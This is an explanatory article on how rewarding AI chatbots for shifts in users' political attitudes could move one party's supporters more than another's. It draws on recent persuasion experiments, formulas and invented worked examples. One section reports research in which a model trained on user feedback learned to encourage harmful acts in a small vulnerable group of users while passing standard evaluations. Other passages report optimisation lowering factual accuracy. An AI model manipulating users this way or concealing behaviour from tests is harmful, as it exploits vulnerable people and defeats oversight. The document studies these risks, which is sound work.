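# How AI rewards for changing attitudes can move one political camp more than another

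## Attitude-change rewards and how AI conversations move political opinions

An attitude-change reward is a training signal for an AI system that developers compute from how much people's stated opinions change after they talk with it. Engineers already routinely train chatbots to produce whatever earns a high score, and political scientists have long measured how much messages change people's opinions. Chatbots now measurably change political opinions in experiments, so a developer could use the size of that change as the score. But a conversation changes some people's opinions more than others', so a score that adds up everyone's change can rise even when most of the change comes from one party's supporters.

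### Rewards, reward models and optimization

The chatbots here are large language models, programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then adjust its behavior in a stage called post-training. Much of post-training uses rewards, which are numbers assigned to a reply or a whole conversation. The reward is higher when the outcome is closer to what the developer wants. During optimization, the model produces many replies, each receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings to make replies like the high-reward ones more common. Developers can therefore train the model without writing down what a good reply looks like.

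Finding out whether a reply changed someone's mind is slow, because somebody has to ask that person. Developers therefore often train a second model, called a reward model, on past cases with known outcomes and use it to predict how a new reply would score. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a reward model to rate several candidate replies for persuasiveness, and the system sent the user the top-scoring one. Other developers use the predicted scores to change the settings of the chatbot itself. Both methods treat two replies with the same predicted score as equally good, whatever else differs between them.

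### How an attitude becomes a number

In the *Science* study, adults in the United Kingdom read statements of political opinion and rated their agreement from 0 to 100. They then talked with an AI and rated the statements again. Suppose a participant rates a statement 40 before the conversation and 52 after it. The AI's arguments may not account for all 12 points of the change, because people answer the same question a little differently each time, and ten minutes of thinking about a subject can change people's opinions even if nobody tries to persuade them.

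Researchers deal with this by adding a control group. They assign some participants at random to a chat about something neutral, or to no persuasive conversation at all. Because chance decides who goes where, the two groups hold much the same opinions at the outset, and whatever would have moved the first group anyway also moves the second. The average effect is then a subtraction:

$$\text{average effect} = \text{mean rating afterwards (treatment)} - \text{mean rating afterwards (control)}$$

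If the people who talked politics with the AI end at 58 on average and the control group ends at 49, the conversation had an average effect of 9 points. Researchers can calculate this without ratings from before the conversation, but they collect those ratings because adjusting for where each person started makes the estimate more precise.

The average effect describes a group. No participant is in both arms of the experiment, so nobody can observe how far the conversation moved any one person, and the 12 points above are only a noisy stand-in for it. A reward, however, needs a score for every conversation. One natural choice takes each user's own change and subtracts $\bar{c}$, the average change in a control group:

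$$r_i = (\text{after}_i - \text{before}_i) - \bar{c}$$

Individual scores are unreliable, but over many randomly assigned users the noise mostly cancels, and the total is close to the number of users multiplied by the average effect. The subtraction lowers every score by the same amount, so it does not change which replies rank highest, but it is needed to interpret the total as the AI's effect.

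### Why anyone would reward attitude change

A developer with the public-spirited aim of reducing polarization might reward movement toward the middle of the scale or warmer feelings toward political opponents, which are different targets. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested a chat assistant that made people more willing to let opponents express their views but didn't change their positions on proposals. A reward computed from those positions would have been about zero.

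A developer might also want people to hold fewer false beliefs. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers told ChatGPT to persuade people with a mistaken view about economics to accept the consensus of academic economists, without fabricating evidence or deceiving them. The researchers then asked those people the same question again. A developer could easily turn the answers into a reward by giving the model a point for each step toward the consensus.

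Companies, campaigns and governments already spend heavily to influence opinion, and for them the reward is the number of points by which people move toward the client's position. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) expect that capable AI persuasion could strengthen whoever can pay for the best systems, or whoever builds them and decides which positions they argue for. They also say that cheap persuasion could instead help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer rivals.

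### Monitoring a model and training it

The same survey answers can be used to monitor a model or to train it. In monitoring, a laboratory or public institute measures how persuasive the model is in an experiment and publishes the average effect, leaving the model's replies unchanged. In training, the developer uses the answers to optimize the model, which changes its replies to increase that effect.

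The same data can be used to measure persuasion and to train a model to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of the transcripts from their comparison of AI with human experts, partly because the conversations contain personal details and partly because anyone could use transcripts labelled with persuasion outcomes to train persuasive models. In their earlier *Science* study, they measured the effects of their conversations and then trained their reward model on many of them. They did this for research, and none of the studies in this section reports a company training a public chatbot on attitude change.

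A gap in the measure leaves a monitoring report incomplete, but it can do more harm when the measure is used as a training reward. Optimization can make an unmeasured problem much worse, because the reward doesn't penalize it.

### How far conversations move people

The *Science* study is the largest of the recent experiments, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 points across the conditions they tested, and estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved people by 2.9 points more.

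Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reported that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the recipient were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The *Science* study similarly found that tailoring added less than half a point. But it also found that conversation did help, and that result probably deserves more weight because the study's sample was much larger.

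Opinions of presidential candidates seem harder to shift than opinions on policy issues, at least in the United States. In a companion study in *Nature* by Lin and colleagues, AI argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The AI moved people by a couple of points on a 0–100 scale of candidate preference, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. In *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, Bailey and Torres (2025) cite a shift of 3.9 points among likely Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris AI, roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that in Canada and Poland, people who talked with an AI that argued for the candidate they liked less moved about 10 points.

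The comparison with human experts, first posted as a preprint in June 2026, provides a better benchmark for these numbers. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants exchanged typed messages with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The humans included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world-championship debaters and professional canvassers. In the experiments on attitudes, the topic was one of ten UK policy positions, and the outcome was the mean of three 0–100 ratings. In the first two experiments, AI moved people 13.9 points relative to a neutral chat. In the third, professional canvassers moved people 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than AI did in the same experiment.

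The debaters did somewhat better than the canvassers, and better still after training with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI. The researchers also tested an AI whose messages they held to roughly the debaters' length and speed:

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before each reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
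| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

When limited to human length and speed, the AI persuaded people about as well as a coached debater did. These limits cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims closely predicted the size of the effect, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. This correlation across 13 conditions doesn't show that extra claims cause more persuasion, but it fits the *Science* study, where instructions to use facts and evidence worked best.

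Most of the attitude change fades. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their own participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to one the researchers could not distinguish from zero. A developer who computes the reward right after the conversation would therefore mostly reward change that does not last.

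Stated attitudes are also a poor guide to what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to persuade people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated. The first experiment had only 15 conditions and the second only 8, so a modest relationship could have gone undetected. Still, anyone who trains a model on survey answers should not assume that a model better at changing those answers will also be better at changing behaviour.

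### Instructed models and paid participants

Almost all of these figures come from experiments in which researchers told the model to persuade and paid people to take part. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*, the computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello noted that participants in the *Nature* study had volunteered and knew they were in an experiment with a chatbot, and that the study didn't measure their actual votes. According to Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the study, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

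It is hard to say which way this biases the numbers. Few people may want to spend 14 minutes (the median in the attitude experiments with human experts) reading dense political argument outside a paid survey, which suggests smaller effects in everyday life. But participants in the *Science* study stayed for seven exchanges on average, though they could have left after two without losing their fee. Walter Quattrociocchi, another computer scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks the published effects are more likely too low, because people meet AI repeatedly in everyday life and may trust it more when it is built into a search engine or messaging app. None of these experiments settles the question, and the preprint on human experts lists the effect of repeated conversations as a topic for future work.

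With an attitude-change reward, unlike in most of these studies, the developer would not need to tell the model to persuade anyone. Optimization would favour any replies that moved the ratings, even in conversations that users began for other purposes. The experiments show that a conversation can move opinions by several points, but they don't measure how a model trained this way would affect its users.

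An average effect also doesn't show which people were affected. The preprint on human experts found that AI's advantage held in 45 of 49 subgroups of participants. But that result compares AI with humans within each subgroup, so AI could beat the humans in every subgroup and still move one twice as far as another. Which people are affected can also depend on what is measured. In an exploratory analysis of the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the attitude change came mainly from people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did.

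Suppose 1,000 users talk with a model about a proposal, 500 from each of two parties, and the average effect is 4 points. Both parties' supporters may have moved by 4 points, or one party's may have moved by 8 while the other's didn't move. The total is 4,000 points either way, so a developer who has only the total cannot tell how much each party's supporters moved.

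## How a reward summed over users can move one camp more than the other

A developer who adds up every user's shift can also do the sum camp by camp, where a camp is the users who support the same party or start on the same side of an issue. Each camp contributes its share of the users multiplied by its group effect, which is the average shift that the conversations caused within it. The average reward per user is the sum of these contributions:

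$$\bar{R} = \sum_g p_g \, \tau_g$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of users in camp $g$ and $\tau_g$ is that camp's group effect. For two parties of equal size, group effects of 4 and 4, 8 and 0, or 12 and −4 all average 4 points. In the last case, the conversations would have pushed one party's supporters away from the position the AI argued for.

The average reward depends on each camp's share of users as well as on the effect in each camp. Moving a camp by one extra point adds that camp's share, $p_g$, to the average. If 70% of users support one party, moving all of them by a point therefore adds more than twice as much reward as moving all of the other party's supporters by a point.

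### From the formula to a claim about training

The formula shows that uneven movement can earn a high reward. It doesn't show that training would produce uneven movement or widen a difference that already exists. That claim needs premises about people and models:

1. The reward depends only on the total, so a point of movement counts the same whichever camp it comes from.
2. The camps differ in responsiveness, meaning that the same amount of argument or evidence moves one further than the other.
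3. The model can vary what moves each camp, either by replying differently to different users or by changing the mix of arguments that everyone gets.

If all of this holds, training favors replies that work on whichever camp yields more movement.

Any reward that simply adds up users' scores satisfies the premise about the total. Camps may differ in responsiveness, though research on backfire often finds that groups respond much alike. But even equally responsive camps can differ in headroom, which is how far they can move before reaching the end of the scale or the rewarded position. For example, supporters who already rate a proposal 92 out of 100 can move only 8 points further toward it.

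The argument also depends on some tradeoff between persuading one camp and persuading the other. If a model could recognize every user's camp and learn the best possible reply for each, there would be no tradeoff, and training would push both camps' shifts as high as they could go. The two shifts might still be unequal, but neither would be smaller because of what the model had learned for the other camp. In practice, a reply has room for only so many arguments and training covers a limited number of conversations, so some tradeoff seems likely.

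### A worked example

An illustrative model makes the competition concrete. Its numbers are invented. Two camps of equal size, A and B, start at 30 and 70 on a 100-point scale, and the reward counts how far each moves toward the other. The AI has a fixed amount of effort, set to 1, to divide between them. One way to picture effort is as space in a reply that everyone reads: some of the space goes to arguments that work on A, and the rest goes to arguments that work on B. The shifts are

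$$s_A = 8\sqrt{e_A}, \qquad s_B = 4\sqrt{e_B}, \qquad e_A + e_B = 1$$

The square roots represent diminishing returns, since four times the effort produces only twice the shift. The same effort always shifts camp A twice as much as camp B.

If the AI splits its effort equally, A moves 5.66 points and B moves 2.83. This is uneven already, though only because the camps differ. But at an equal split, a little more effort on A adds twice as much reward as the same effort on B, so optimization moves effort toward A. As it does so, the returns from A fall and those from B rise, and the total is highest where they are equal:

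$$\frac{8}{\sqrt{e_A}} = \frac{4}{\sqrt{e_B}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad e_A = 0.8, \; e_B = 0.2$$

Camp A now moves 7.16 points and camp B moves 1.79. A moves four times as far because it is twice as responsive and the extra effort directed at it doubles its advantage.

The average over all users rises from 50 to 52.68. This change of 2.68 points is the net displacement. It brings the population closer to the position of camp B, the camp that is harder to persuade.

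The same method applies when the camps are equally responsive but differ in size. Suppose the multiplier is 6 for both and 70% of users belong to camp A. Effort on A reaches more people, so maximizing the sum shifts A by 5.51 and B by 2.36.

| Case | Effort on A | Shift in A | Shift in B | Average reward | Net displacement toward B's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal camps, A more responsive, effort split equally | 0.50 | 5.66 | 2.83 | 4.24 | 1.41 |
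| Equal camps, A more responsive, sum maximized | 0.80 | 7.16 | 1.79 | 4.47 | 2.68 |
| 70% in A, equally responsive, effort split equally | 0.50 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 1.70 |
| 70% in A, equally responsive, sum maximized | 0.84 | 5.51 | 2.36 | 4.57 | 3.15 |

With equal camps, optimization raises the reward by only about 5% but nearly doubles net displacement. A developer watching only the reward would see a small improvement and miss the larger change. In the third row, both camps move by the same amount, but the population average still moves toward B's side because more people move in that direction.

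### How much depends on the assumptions

The 4:1 ratio comes from the square root. If each shift is instead $r\,e^{a}$, where $r$ is the camp's responsiveness and $a$ is between 0 and 1, maximizing the sum over equal camps gives

$$\frac{s_A}{s_B} = \left(\frac{r_A}{r_B}\right)^{1/(1-a)}$$

When $a$ is ¼, returns fall off quickly, and a 2:1 difference in responsiveness becomes a difference of about 2.5:1 in movement. When $a$ is ¾, the difference in movement is 16:1. So the model supports the claim that optimization can amplify a difference between camps, but it can't be used to estimate how large the amplification would be for a real chatbot.

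When the camps differ in size, the result depends on whether the AI's effort is shared across users. If effort means space in a shared reply, or training time spent learning arguments that the AI can reuse with everyone, the same effort produces more total movement in a larger camp. But if the AI spends effort on each user separately, for instance through longer conversations, moving a larger camp also takes proportionately more effort. The advantage of size then cancels out, and equally responsive camps move equally far. A 2:1 difference in responsiveness doesn't cancel out, and under the square root it still becomes a 4:1 difference in movement.

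Optimization can also make movement more even. Suppose an untrained model happens to use only arguments that appeal to camp A, so A moves 8 points and camp B doesn't move at all. Training on the sum would then shift some effort to B, because the first arguments that work on B add more movement than the last few that work on A. Training favors the camp where extra effort yields the most extra movement, which isn't necessarily the camp that has moved furthest so far.

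### Four rewards compared

So far the reward has counted movement toward the other camp. Developers could count attitude change in other ways, which would differ in whom they move and where. The table below applies four rewards to the equal-sized camps with responsiveness of 8 and 4. Everyone in a camp starts at its average. A plus sign means movement up the scale.

| Reward | Shift in A | Shift in B | Net displacement |
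|---|---|---|---|
| Movement toward a fixed position, here 100 | +7.16 | +1.79 | +4.47 |
| Absolute change, in any direction | 7.16 up or down | 1.79 up or down | 2.68 or 4.47, up or down |
| Narrowing of the gap between camps | +7.16 | −1.79 | +2.68 |
| Movement toward a correct answer, here 70 | +8.00 | 0 | +4.00 |

A campaign or company that wants support for its proposal would reward movement toward a fixed position. If that position is at the end of the scale, everyone who moves as intended moves in the same direction, and the average reward is the net displacement. The developer is then rewarding a shift of the population toward one side. A developer who wants to encourage moderation might instead choose a fixed position in the middle of the scale. Camps on opposite sides of it have to move in opposite directions, so their displacements partly offset each other. The net displacement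 then depends on each camp's size, responsiveness and distance from the middle.

Absolute change ignores direction, so it counts backfire as a success. It also counts random ups and downs in people's answers as positive, although these mostly cancel in signed scores. Suppose unpersuaded people's second ratings scatter around their first in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Their average absolute change is about 8 points, which the developer can subtract using a control group. But after the subtraction, persuading five users by 4 points each earns only about 3 points in total, because most of each small shift is lost in the noise. Persuading one user by 20 points earns about 12. The same 20 points of real movement earn roughly four times as much when they come from one person, so this reward favors a model that finds the few people it can move a long way.

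A developer who wants less polarization might reward a narrower gap between the two camps' averages. Computing this reward requires knowing each user's camp. The size of the camps no longer matters, since the gap is a difference between two averages. In the example with 70% of users in camp A and equal responsiveness, maximizing this reward would move both camps 4.24 points. Responsiveness still matters as much as before. In the example with equal-sized camps, splitting effort equally narrows the gap from 40 points to 31.51. Maximizing the reward narrows it to 31.06, less than half a point further, but nearly doubles the net displacement. The reward would also be at its maximum if one camp stayed where it was and the other adopted its position entirely.

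A reward for movement toward a factual answer key gives nothing for changing the mind of someone who is already right. If the correct answer in the example is 70, camp B has no headroom, so all the effort goes to camp A. If the answer is 30, only B moves. A real key would cover many questions, and each camp's total movement would depend on which ones the developer included. A key consisting mostly of questions that one party's supporters get wrong would move those supporters more, even if both parties were equally willing to accept corrections. Choosing questions on which both sides make equally large errors would balance the headroom, but any difference in responsiveness would remain.

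### Learning which users to move

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used a related reward to test whether a model would learn to treat different users differently. They trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from simulated users, whose thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings came from other language models. In one setting the chatbot acted as a therapist, and users described harmful things they wanted to do. Most of the simulated users rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them.

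The model learned to encourage the minority and behave normally with everyone else, even when the minority was only 2% of users. It identified them from their background descriptions, and still did so when the descriptions did not say that the users were gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original, presumably because so few conversations triggered the harmful behavior.

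In another of their settings, which involved politics, the chatbot inferred a user's opinion from the wording of a question and learned to agree with it, however extreme it was. This suggests that even a small model can detect which side a user is on. Agreement earns approval but doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind. If the chatbot were rewarded for changing attitudes instead, it could use the same information to help find out whose attitudes can still shift and which arguments might shift them.

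Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotators who rate its replies, so it can't learn their individual weaknesses. Users, however, reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation. An attitude-change reward has to come from those users, so it is easier to exploit than a reward based on annotators' ratings.

The therapy result does not yet show that a model would learn to target a party. The experiments used only simulated users, of two types that gave opposite ratings to the same reply. Supporters of two parties would respond much more alike, and a survey answer is a noisy measure of whether a reply worked. So a model would need many more conversations to learn that an argument moves one party's supporters 3 points further than the other's.

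### A reward model trained on belief change

The reward model in the *Science* study is the closest existing example of a reward for attitude change. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict, from a conversation so far, how much the participant's belief would change. At each turn it picked from at least 12 candidate replies in one experiment and 20 in another. This was a mild kind of optimization, because the reward model only selected among the chatbot's replies and didn't train the chatbot to write new ones.

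On open models, which anyone can download and modify, selection added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3. It raised the small Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with GPT-4o. On leading commercial models it added only 0.63 points to an average effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this may be because commercial models give more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose between. They also had the system choose only among drafts written under the same persuasion instructions, and expect that choosing across different instructions would work better. The same limits probably apply to any partisan side effect, because a reward model can't widen the difference between camps much if all the drafts would affect the camps in the same way.

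Selection had one measurable side effect. On the open models, the share of the AI's claims that fact-checking rated as accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points, while the commercial models showed no clear change. Accuracy wasn't part of the reward model's score, and it fell while the score improved, though nobody had designed the reward model to prefer inaccurate replies.

The decline in accuracy shows that optimizing for belief change can worsen something the score doesn't measure. The score doesn't measure the balance between camps either, but one plausible cause of the decline may have no political equivalent. Selection on the open models raised the number of checkable claims by about 1.15 per conversation, and elsewhere in the study the versions of the AI that made the most claims also tended to be the least accurate. Whether partisan balance would also worsen depends on whether the most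 persuasive replies are the ones that move the camps most unevenly.

The study did find a large difference by starting position. The AI moved participants 9.4 points on average, but it moved those who initially disagreed with the position it argued for 15.2 points. In the most persuasive conditions, the estimated effects were 15.9 points overall and 26.1 among initial opponents. The gap therefore grew from 5.8 points to 10.2 as the AI became more persuasive, although both effects grew by similar proportions (69% and 74%).

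These figures combine the effects of different models, instructions and training methods, so they don't isolate the effect of the reward model. Opponents also had more room to move toward the AI's position than people who already agreed with it. The initial opponents were not a single political camp, because Hackenburg and colleagues chose a politically balanced set of issues and had the AI argue for left-leaning positions in some conversations and right-leaning ones in others. Opponents would often have been conservatives when the AI argued for a left-leaning position and liberals when it argued for a right-leaning one, so much of their extra movement would have cancelled out across the study.

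A developer with a single proposal would have no such balance. If one party's supporters mostly opposed the proposal, they would make up most of the initial opponents. An AI that moved opponents furthest would then move that party furthest, even if it had no information about anyone's party and gave everyone the same arguments.

### Why weak tailoring doesn't rule out skew

In the same study, tailoring replies to the user produced a small gain of 0.43 points. Tailoring helps only if different messages work better on different people, so Hackenburg and colleagues read this as support for theories in which people differ little in how they respond. If they are right, a model given every user's party would gain little from treating the parties differently.

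This is good evidence against one route to uneven movement, but it leaves another open. The gain from tailoring depends on whether different messages work best for different people. It says little about how far each group moves when everyone gets the same message. An invented example shows how the two can come apart:

| Message | Shift in camp A | Shift in camp B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 4 | 6.0 |
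| Y | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

A reward model limited to one message for everyone would choose X. Tailoring would mean sending X to camp A and Y to camp B, which raises the average by only half a point, to 6.5. That gain is close to what the *Science* study found. But choosing X over Y for everyone widens the difference between the camps from 1 point to 4. In this example, tailoring would narrow the difference to 3 points, since camp B would move 5 points instead of 4.

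The *Science* study fits this pattern, since participants who were initially opposed moved much further than the average participant. In the same experiments, tailoring added less than half a point.

Tailoring replies to the user may also matter somewhat more when a reward model selects them. In the second experiment, the reward model sometimes received information about the user, including ideology, party and initial attitude. This information added about 0.9 points on open models that used the reward model to select replies, and at most about a quarter of a point without the reward model. The estimates with the reward model are imprecise, with confidence intervals running from just above zero to about 1.8 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, it is small compared with the gap between opponents and everyone else.

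Checking whether a chatbot gives Democrats and Republicans the same replies would not be enough to rule out partisan skew, because those replies could use arguments that mostly move one of the two groups.

### Training on changes in readers' ratings

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues reported an experiment that comes closer to training on attitude change, because it altered the model's own parameters. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other developers had modified so that it rarely refused requests. They trained it first on web pages promoting conspiracy theories, which stopped it from refusing instructions to persuade, and then on persuasive arguments from a dataset published by Anthropic.

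For the last stage, Dalmiere and colleagues used the same dataset's ratings of how much people agreed with a claim before and after reading an argument for it. They paired arguments for the same claim, marked the one that had raised agreement more as the winner, and trained the model to prefer winners. This method, called preference optimization, uses comparisons between replies instead of a numerical reward, but here the comparisons came directly from attitude change.

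The researchers then had 835 people in the United States read texts on ten issues, including statehood for Puerto Rico and Washington, DC, a ban on fossil fuels and the future of the penny. Each group's texts came from the model at one of its three training stages, from GPT-4, or from a set of neutral statements. The average change in agreement, on the study's own scale, was 0.103 after conspiracy training and 0.178 after further training on persuasive arguments. Preference optimization raised it to 0.185, but the researchers couldn't distinguish that increase from zero. Texts from GPT-4 changed agreement no more than the neutral statements did.

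In this case, training on rating changes added little or nothing to what the model had already learned by imitating arguments. This may be because the preference stage reused arguments that the model had already trained on, which left it little to learn. In the *Science* study, by contrast, training models to imitate successful conversations had no clear effect on persuasion, while selection by predicted belief change increased it. If a method doesn't increase attitude change, there is no reason to expect it to redistribute that change between camps, so evidence that the method works is needed before worrying about which camp it moves more.

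The differences between the five kinds of text depended on readers' initial attitudes (F(4, 825) = 5.33, p < .001), so training that made the texts more persuasive on average did not increase their persuasiveness equally for all readers.

This result doesn't show a partisan pattern, because Dalmiere and colleagues measured initial attitude as a person's average agreement with all ten statements. Someone who wants to expand the Supreme Court and someone who wants to keep the penny both score higher on that measure, so it is a poor proxy for party. It is also unclear who moved more. The follow-up estimates put GPT-4 ahead of the neutral texts at low, middle and high initial attitudes, which is hard to reconcile with the two groups' almost identical averages. The study also wasn't preregistered, and the data violated several assumptions of the planned analysis. The finding that initial attitude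 mattered seems reasonably solid, but the study doesn't establish in which direction.

Neither experiment tested whether optimization widened a difference between parties. Dalmiere and colleagues asked participants for their political orientation but left it out of the analysis. Hackenburg and colleagues recorded ideology and party affiliation, but none of the 170 tables in their supplement breaks the effects down by either. The Hackenburg data could be used to compare replies chosen by the reward model with ordinary replies, separately for left-wing and right-wing participants and for left-leaning and right-leaning positions. If the reward model increased attitude change more on one side than on the other, optimization would have changed the balance between them.

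Even that test would miss small differences between the camps. The reward model's average gain of 2.32 points on open models has a standard error of 0.22. If participants divided evenly into two camps, the standard error of the difference between the camps' gains would be about twice that, or 0.44. The gain would have to be roughly 0.9 points larger in one camp than in the other for researchers to confidently distinguish the difference from zero.

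## Who changes their mind in AI conversations: party, certainty and topic

Several experiments have measured how far an AI moved people on each side of a political question. Most gave the two sides different arguments, which makes the results hard to interpret. If an AI moves Republicans further toward a liberal proposal than it moves Democrats toward a conservative one, Republicans may be easier to persuade, or the case for the liberal proposal may be stronger.

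### Supporters of Harris and Trump

The most direct evidence on party comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*), which studied elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Two months before the 2024 US election, the researchers randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to chat with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The AI discussed either the candidates' policy positions or their personalities. Participants rated their preference before and after the chat on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump).

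In chats about policy positions, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris, more than twice as far as the 1.51 points that likely Harris voters moved toward Trump (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

Everyone in this experiment talked with an advocate for one candidate or the other, so there was no neutral chat to use as a baseline. People who start near the end of a scale tend to drift back toward the middle when asked again, and a before-and-after change can include that drift. Comparing similar people who talked with opposite advocates is safer. Across the whole sample, the two groups ended 2.9 points apart. The regression results imply a gap of about 3.7 points among people one standard deviation to the Trump side of the average and about 2.1 points among people one standard deviation to the Harris side.

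Trump's supporters probably responded more, but the evidence is fairly weak. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the gap per standard deviation runs from 0.04 to 1.51 points, which only just excludes zero. The subject of the chat mattered at least as much. The gap between the two groups was about 3.8 points when the AI discussed policy positions and about 1.9 when it discussed personalities.

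Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. The pro-Harris AI raised the share choosing Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump AI raised the share choosing Trump by 1.4 points. Neither effect differed detectably between Harris's supporters and Trump's.

One reason may be that the AI affected supporters in another way, by making them more likely to vote. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that the AI had instructions to encourage its own candidate's supporters to vote and to discourage the other candidate's. The encouragement worked about equally well for both parties:

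| AI argued for | Change in Harris supporters' stated likelihood of voting | Change in Trump supporters' stated likelihood of voting |
|---|---|---|
| Harris | +2.4 | +0.2 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Trump | +0.4 (not distinguishable from zero) | +2.6 |

The discouragement failed, at least judging by people's stated intentions. Most of the increase came from people who had put their likelihood of voting below 100%, since the rest could not go any higher.

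The developer's choice of survey question for the reward therefore also determines which camp the AI moves. If the AI argues for Harris, it would get a reward based on candidate preference mostly by changing the answers of Trump's supporters, and a reward based on turnout mostly by changing those of Harris's supporters.

### The same test in Canada and Poland

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,530 people before the 2025 Canadian election and 2,118 people before the 2025 Polish election. In Canada the AI argued for Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, or Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader. In Poland it argued for the more liberal Rafał Trzaskowski or the more conservative Karol Nawrocki.

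In both countries, people who talked with AIs arguing for opposing candidates ended about 10 points apart. This time the gap did not clearly depend on whom people had preferred at the start. The AI was about equally effective in each direction. With its standard instructions, it moved the average Canadian participant 4.6 points toward Carney or 5.2 toward Poilievre, and the average Polish participant 5.2 points toward whichever candidate it argued for.

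These averages include people who already preferred the AI's candidate. News reports put the movement among opponents at about 10 points. Both sets of numbers can be correct if supporters hardly moved, which would mean the AI mostly changed the minds of people who initially opposed its candidate, whichever candidate that was.

The effects on turnout were less consistent. In Poland, Trzaskowski's supporters became more likely to say they would vote after talking with the AI that favored him than after talking with the one that favored Nawrocki, a difference of 4.4 points. Nawrocki's supporters showed no such effect from the AI that favored their candidate. In Canada, the AI had no clear effect on turnout in either camp.

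The Polish data also contain a warning about treating responsiveness as a fixed property of a camp. Under the standard instructions, some participants talked with a GPT model and others with DeepSeek, a model from the Chinese company of that name. The regression estimates imply the following gaps between people who met opposite advocates:

| Model | Gap among people leaning toward Trzaskowski | Gap among people leaning toward Nawrocki |
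|---|---|---|
| GPT | 1.4 points | 13.8 points |
| DeepSeek | 12.6 points | 10.0 points |

"Leaning" means one standard deviation from the average starting preference. With GPT, nearly all the persuasion happened on one side, while with DeepSeek it was spread fairly evenly across both. Lin and colleagues ran many comparisons, and this one included only 523 people, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. But if the pattern is real, a developer could change which camp moves more by changing the model.

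In an exploratory analysis, Lin and colleagues found other differences that may matter as much as party. They used causal forests, a machine-learning method that searches for groups with unusually large or small effects. In Canada, the most useful predictor was general trust in AI, and people with more trust moved further. In Poland, it was age, and older people moved less. If two parties' supporters differ in age or trust in AI, they could move unequally even if party itself has no influence.

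### When every argument points the same way

An earlier set of experiments appears to show the opposite of the American result, with Democrats more responsive than Republicans. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. Participants read a single message written by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and rated their support for a proposal from 0 to 100. Compared with a neutral text, the messages raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points and for an assault-weapons ban by 1.8 points. In the third experiment, they raised support by an average of 3.2 points across four policies: a carbon tax, a larger child tax credit, paid parental leave and automatic voter registration.

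When Bai and colleagues combined the two experiments on bans, the effect was 5.2 points larger for strong Democrats than for strong Republicans (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 8.2). The average effects were small, so strong Republicans would hardly have moved if the effect changes steadily from one end of the party scale to the other.

But the AI argued only for the bans. A strong Republican who resists a message in favor of an assault-weapons ban might have been quite receptive to a message against one. The experiments therefore can't show whether Democrats and Republicans differ in how easily they change their minds or in how they respond to this kind of proposal. Messages written by ordinary people produced a similar pattern, with a difference of 3.9 points, so it doesn't seem to be specific to AI.

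A developer who trains a model to raise support for an assault-weapons ban would also be arguing in only one direction, and the reward would still come mostly from Democrats, whatever the reason they moved more. The confound matters if the developer wants to apply the result to another proposal.

### Whether people think the AI is on their side

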